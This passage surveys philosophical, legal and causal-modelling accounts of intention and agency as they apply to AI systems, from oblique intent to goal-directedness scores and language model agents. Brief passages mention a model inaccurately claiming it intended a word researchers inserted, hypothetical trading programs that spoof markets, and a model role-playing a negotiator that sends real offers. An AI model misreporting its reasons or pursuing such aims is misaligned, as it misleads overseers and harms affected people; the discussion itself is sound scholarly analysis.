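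The requirement about means has some support from the courts. In a 1960 case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. Both definitions agree with the court, because if the mayor had been going to take a bribe anyway, the man could have exposed him without paying one.

The two definitions differ more over *conditional intent*. Ashton describes a carjacker who threatened to kill people if they did not hand over their keys. The carjacker argued that he did not intend to kill anyone, because he would have done so only if they refused. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence.

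Suppose a driver will refuse with probability 0.1, and a carjacker can take the car only if the driver hands over the keys or is dead. The carjacker values the car at 100 and the driver's death at −30. His expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97 if he is ready to shoot and 90 if he is bluffing. Bluffing would also have an expected value of 97 if the driver were certain to die after refusing. The 2024 definition therefore implies that the carjacker intends the driver to die in the setting where the driver refuses.

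The 2018 definition implies that the carjacker intends to affect whether the driver dies, but it then treats whichever result is better for him as the one he intends. He would get 90 if the driver always lived and 70 if the driver always died, so the definition implies that he intends the driver to live. In a sense he does, since he would rather have the keys, but the Supreme Court was right not to excuse him on that ground.

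### Is leaving out oblique intent a mistake?

The House of Lords held in *R v Woollin* that a jury in a murder trial in England and Wales may infer intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. The American Model Penal Code more sharply separates aiming at a result, which it calls acting *purposely*, from being aware that the result is practically certain, which it calls acting *knowingly*. Recklessness and negligence are its lower levels of culpability.

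*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* adds a formal version of oblique intent to the 2018 definition. A side effect counts as obliquely intended if the agent directly intends some other outcome and either of these probabilities is above a chosen threshold:

- the probability of the side effect, given the action;
- the probability of the side effect, given the action and the success of the agent's aim.

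The second condition covers an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers have the same chance of dying. But the owner can collect the insurance money only if the bomb explodes, and the explosion would kill the passengers. Their deaths therefore have a probability of 1 given the owner's success, so the owner obliquely intends them.

This makes closeness less important in practice. The gangster was certain that shooting the witness in the head would kill him, so he intended the death at least obliquely, however he describes his aim. But someone who throws the switch in the ordinary trolley case also obliquely intends the one person's death. Oblique intent does not distinguish the two cases, so treating them differently requires a justification or defence.

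The choice of variables still matters. Ashton repeats a legal scholar's example of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would otherwise kill the child. The scholar argued that people do not obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid it. Suppose the model has separate variables for the child's survival and injury. The father aims at survival, and the injury is a virtually certain side effect, so the formal definition implies that he obliquely intends the injury.

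We could instead use a single variable for the child's condition, with the values unharmed, injured and dead. The injury is then no longer a separate side effect. But the 2018 definition implies that the father *directly* intends the injury, because it is the best condition that throwing the child can produce. He actually intends the child to be injured *rather than dead*, and neither model represents this contrast properly.

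Ward and colleagues say that they are defining direct intent, so they leave out oblique intent by choice. This is reasonable because direct intent concerns an agent's reasons, which depend on what it values, whereas the formal test for oblique intent uses only probabilities once we know that the agent was aiming at something else. If a definition combined the two, we could no longer use it to tell whether Bob burned his garage for the money or to destroy Alice's car.

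Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has always been more than a report of someone's inner state. Courts also use it to allocate blame and manage risk, and they sometimes impute it for those purposes. If so, the rule about virtually certain deaths may partly reflect a decision about how severely to treat people who knowingly kill, which a theory of reasons for acting need not reproduce. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), some lawyers avoid the question of mental states for harms caused by algorithms by focusing on negligence, which depends on what a hypothetical reasonable actor would have done.

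The omission would become a mistake if an engineer used direct intent as the only safeguard. A program forbidden to directly intend anyone's death could still choose to bomb a plane for the insurance money. Ashton expects algorithms to do more harm through side effects than on purpose, so this gap could matter a great deal.

Oblique intent would not be enough by itself either. *Spoofing* is the offence of placing orders in a financial market with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. An honest trading program might place orders at many prices, predict that it will almost certainly cancel most of them as the market moves, and cancel as many as a spoofing program does. Only the spoofing program places its orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, so telling the two apart requires a test of the program's reasons.

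## When is a system enough of an agent to have intentions?

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold. It would leave the heating off if the room were going to be warm anyway, much as Bob would leave his garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him regardless. So if we apply the assurance test carelessly, the thermostat intends to warm the room, which few people would accept literally. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything can count as an agent if we may choose its utility function freely. Even a rock maximises its expected utility by lying still if we assign it a utility of 10 whatever happens, because every policy is then equally good for it.

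The behavioural test that Ward and colleagues propose is whether a guarantee would change an agent's *policy*, not just its actions. The thermostat's policy is to heat the room whenever its sensor reads below 20 degrees. If the room were certain to be warm, the sensor would never read below 20 and the thermostat would never turn on the heat, but its policy would stay the same. Bob, however, would switch to a different policy if someone guaranteed him the money.

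### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

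In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slides the wrong way. The cheese is usually on the right. We can work out the mouse's chance of getting the cheese under these conditions and under some others:

| Chance that the mouse goes the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
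|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the mouse chooses right in the first and last rows and left in the other two, this is good evidence that it makes its choices to get the cheese. The mouse has to know about each change, just as Bob has to know that someone has guaranteed him the money. It could learn about each change through many trials under the new conditions.

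Kenton and colleagues represent these experiments by giving each variable in the causal model a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that determines it. The mouse's policy is one mechanism, and the slipperiness of the ice is part of another. If changing the ice would change the policy, the graph has an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the mouse's. Further experiments distinguish ends from means. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

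By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) as agents only together with their training process, because the policy usually stays fixed after training and only retraining would adapt it to a new environment.

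This has an odd consequence for accident investigations. Suppose a company rewards a car for hitting pedestrians during training, then freezes its policy and puts it on the road. The car on its own would not be an agent, so it would have no intentions, however reliably it drove at people. The aim would belong to the larger system that includes the training. Investigators may be right to look there for someone to blame, but the car's purpose then depends on its history, so an identical car that got the same policy through a programming error would have no such purpose.

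Language models are a harder case because their weights, the numbers they learned in training, usually stay fixed while people use them, but they can still respond to new information in the prompt. If we told a language model in charge of the heating that the heater now cooled the room, it would probably leave the heater off in cold weather. The essay *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. It places language models in the last and highest group, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

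Yet a language model still applies one fixed function to whatever text it receives, just as a thermostat applies one to the temperature. If we gave the thermostat a second sensor that detected whether the heater was heating or cooling and reversed the switch if necessary, we could describe the reversal as a change of policy or as the same policy with an extra observation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection. It describes a mouse with and without mechanism variables, and the algorithm Kenton and colleagues use finds an agent only when those variables are included, although the two descriptions are essentially the same model.

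It therefore seems better to treat adaptation as a matter of degree. The improved thermostat can cope with one change its designers foresaw, while Bob could respond sensibly to many that nobody had prepared him for. *Agency from a causal perspective* also treats agency as a matter of degree, along several dimensions. A human is more of an agent than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, pursues its goal more coherently than people do but has far fewer options.

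### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues propose a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It compares how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a particular goal with how well we could predict it by guessing at random:

Goal-directedness = max E[Σ (log π\*(*d* | *o*) − log(1/*n*))]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, *d* is the option the system takes, *o* is what it observes beforehand and *n* is the number of options. The average, E, is over the system's actual behaviour. The predictions come from π\*, a model policy that pursues the goal with some level of competence, and we use whichever level fits best. At each level, π\* is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so that we assume as little as possible about the system. For a single decision, this means choosing each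 option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β increases, the policy chooses the best option more often.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The model that fits best has β = log 2, or about 0.69, and also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

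| Chance of going towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

A rock with a constant utility function scores 0, because assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behavior no better than guessing. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, even if it believes it can.

A high score does not establish an intention, however. If Bob burns his garage without any information about the insurer, he gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goals of collecting the money and destroying Alice's car. He even gets 0.69 for the goal of keeping her car safe, because the measure does not distinguish between pursuing a goal and consistently doing the opposite. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could fix this last problem.

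The scores are more informative if Bob's circumstances vary. Suppose the insurer will pay 80 per cent of the time, a letter tells Bob in advance whether it will, and he burns the garage only if it will. He then scores 0.69 for his full utility function, 0.55 for the payment alone and 0.19 for destroying the car. The score for the car is still above 0 because he burns the car more often than not.

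The thermostat also scores well. If the room is equally likely to be warm or cold and the thermostat always chooses correctly, it scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. Scores add up over decisions, so a thermostat that makes 100 such choices scores about 69, while an agent that makes ten perfect choices, each among four options, scores only about 14. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting at random. The thermostat's higher score would be absurd as a measure of sophistication, but it is reasonable here, because we have plenty of evidence that thermostats keep rooms warm.

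This interpretation also explains one of MacDermott and colleagues' experimental results. A simulated agent had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 18.9 when any of four squares would do. Many policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. They then searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and the score stayed at around 32 to 35 whatever the size of the target. The agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal than the one its designers had set predicted its behaviour better.

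A system's goal-directedness score depends on which goals we consider. A language model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the maximum score for the goal of writing exactly those words. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little, and that an outcome in the world, such as whether a user says "banana", would be more useful. A low score can also mean that we have not thought of the right goal.

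### Groups that behave like one agent

Sometimes the parts of a system are agents too. Kenton and colleagues discuss *actor-critic* programs, which learn by reinforcement. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. By the graphical test, neither part has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, because the actor's objective depends only on the critic's predictions and the critic's objective depends only on their accuracy. Yet the program as a whole steers the world towards states that bring reward.

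Jørgensen and colleagues explain when we can treat such a combination as a single agent. They compare a detailed model of the parts with a simpler model that has one agent in their place. The simpler model is valid if it correctly predicts the results of every intervention that we can translate into its terms. They prove that modelling a one-step actor-critic program as one agent that maximises reward meets this condition. This agent does have an incentive to control the state of the world, so the program as a whole could intend an outcome that neither part intends.

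They also require that a *non-trivial* agent behave differently in at least two situations, which excludes the rock. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if no member's policy responds to anything.

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted the new levels of pollution with a model that treated each country as a single agent. The model's error was 88.6 per cent smaller than that from assuming no change when each country adopted the median vote, and 95.0 per cent smaller when citizens were charged for the effect of their votes on others. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the model's error was 9.3 per cent larger than that from assuming no change. So whether it makes sense to talk about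 what a country is trying to do may depend on how it makes decisions. Real countries would be harder to model because their citizens, unlike the simulated ones, don't always vote in their own best interests.

### Is it enough to be predictable?

All three approaches owe something to Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. We take this stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts what it does, and that there is nothing more to having them. He considered the objection that a lectern would qualify, since we could predict that it will not move by assuming it wants to stay where it is. He replied that we already knew it would not move, so assuming the desire does not help us predict anything.

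Dennett's view has the advantage of matching how we treat one another. We decide what people intend by watching and listening to them, without examining their brains. But several philosophers and computer scientists have thought that intention requires more.

One possible requirement is commitment over time. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) defines intention using *persistent goals*. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something it believes is not yet true, and will keep this goal until it believes it has succeeded or never can. In a weaker version, the agent may also drop the goal if its reason for having it disappears. This offers another way to identify side effects. Suppose Bob plans on Monday to burn his garage on Friday, and on Wednesday he learns that Alice has moved her car. He will not try to get her to bring it back, so destroying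 the car was never his persistent goal.

*Towards Responsible AI* instead treats an intention quotient that stays high over time as commitment. Its exceptions for events that are almost certain or almost impossible closely resemble the two situations in which Cohen and Levesque allow an agent to give up a persistent goal, but they depend on the analyst's probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs. The quotient can also stay high without commitment. A driver who works out the best route again at every junction may stay on the motorway all the way to work only because it remains the best route. We could test for commitment by offering the driver a slightly faster route halfway, since a committed driver might not bother to reconsider.

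Commitment matters mainly for plans. Someone who catches a falling glass does so to stop it breaking, though they had no such goal a second earlier. A system that lacks commitment may have no intentions for the future, but it can still act for a purpose.

Another possible requirement is that agents know what they are doing. Kenton and colleagues' mouse need not know anything about its own policy, and neither need a firm. Anscombe, by contrast, considered knowledge without observation central to intentional action. But she accepted that animals can have intentions even though they cannot express them, so requiring everything with an intention to answer "Why?" would be too strict. Language models, however, can nearly always produce an answer. In the experiment with inserted words, Claude Opus 4.1 even said it had meant to use a word that researchers had chosen for it. Such answers are good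 evidence of intention only if they depend in the right way on whatever produced the action.

A third requirement, which Davidson would have supported, is that internal states cause the behaviour. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems whose internal architecture makes them capable of agency. The philosopher Ned Block showed why someone might require this by describing a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but it only looks them up, and the reasons for choosing them were its programmers' rather than its own.

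Dennett's defenders can answer that nobody could build such a machine, because it would have to store far too many conversations. Any real system that copes with so many situations has to work out its responses. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents partly supports this, but their proof recovers an agent's causal model from its choices, so a large enough table of stored choices would also qualify.

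In practice, the two sides could often use the same evidence. MacDermott and colleagues measure behaviour, but they accept that examining a neural network's workings might reveal which outcomes it is pursuing, and that such findings might still hold when the environment changes. In 2024, they thought the methods for this were still too immature.

### Do language model agents have intentions?

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some AI agents already have free will in a functional sense. These agents combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to carry out their plans. The conclusion depends on a claim about intentions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* lists Martela's three conditions: the agent must act on deliberate intentions rather than by reflex or accident, it must have real alternatives, and its own states or intentions must cause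 what it does.

Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and some fictional killer drones, and found that both meet the conditions. According to The Debrief, Martela argues that we have to assume the latest AI agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. Because the drones are fictional, they illustrate the conditions without showing that any real drone meets them. For Voyager, the argument is only as strong as Dennett's claim that being predictable in this way is enough.

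Martela also builds on Christian List, who sets a higher standard. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) asks whether it is *indispensable* for explaining a system to view it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls its actions. This excludes the thermostat, since its wiring explains everything it does. Nobody can yet explain most of what a language model agent does from its weights alone. If researchers learned to, List's test might imply that the agent no longer had intentions, although nothing about it had changed. The same could happen to people if neuroscience advanced far enough. List describes the kind of free will that passes this test as pragmatic, so he may accept that it depends partly on what we need in order to explain things.

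The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are like agents that create risks but have no intentions. They wrote that the law can either ascribe intentions to such entities anyway or apply a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. John Searle objected more generally that any meaning in a computer's states comes from the people who designed it. On this view, no amount of purposeful behaviour would show that a language model has intentions of its own.

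Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never needed intentions to be original in Searle's sense. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes by combining what several employees knew or by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's. Gervais and Nay think courts could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and hold the people or companies behind it responsible. They say this does not require the system to be conscious and would not make it a legal person or give it moral standing.

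Gervais and Nay's evidence includes an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working web server that checked users' identities. Across 50 trials, they introduced obstacles such as missing software, denied permissions and corrupted settings. The agent never replaced the task with a different one. When it gave up, it cited the obstacles, which is one of the grounds on which Cohen and Levesque allow an agent to drop a persistent goal. It almost never repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of obstacle than with mild ones, because it abandoned the broken tools and tried something new.

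The agent's changes of method are better evidence of intention than its constant goal, which even a thermostat has, because they show the agent adapting to what its actions could achieve. But the agent had been told what to do, and presumably still had its instructions in front of it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could stick to a plan of its own. The researchers also did not test whether it would have stopped if a suitable server had already been running, so we do not know whether it was trying to provide a server or to complete the exercise of building one.

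It can also be unclear who has the intention. *Agency from a causal perspective* lists the characters that language models play as agents, along with bacteria, football teams and governments. Suppose a language model is writing a story about a poisoner. If we add to the story that the victim is already dead, the poisoner puts the poison away, but the model carries on writing, so the death was the poisoner's aim and not the model's. The poisoner's aim is harmless in a story, but a model might also play a ruthless negotiator while sending real offers to companies. To find out whose aim the offers serve, we could tell the model that the role-play is over and see whether it keeps sending them.
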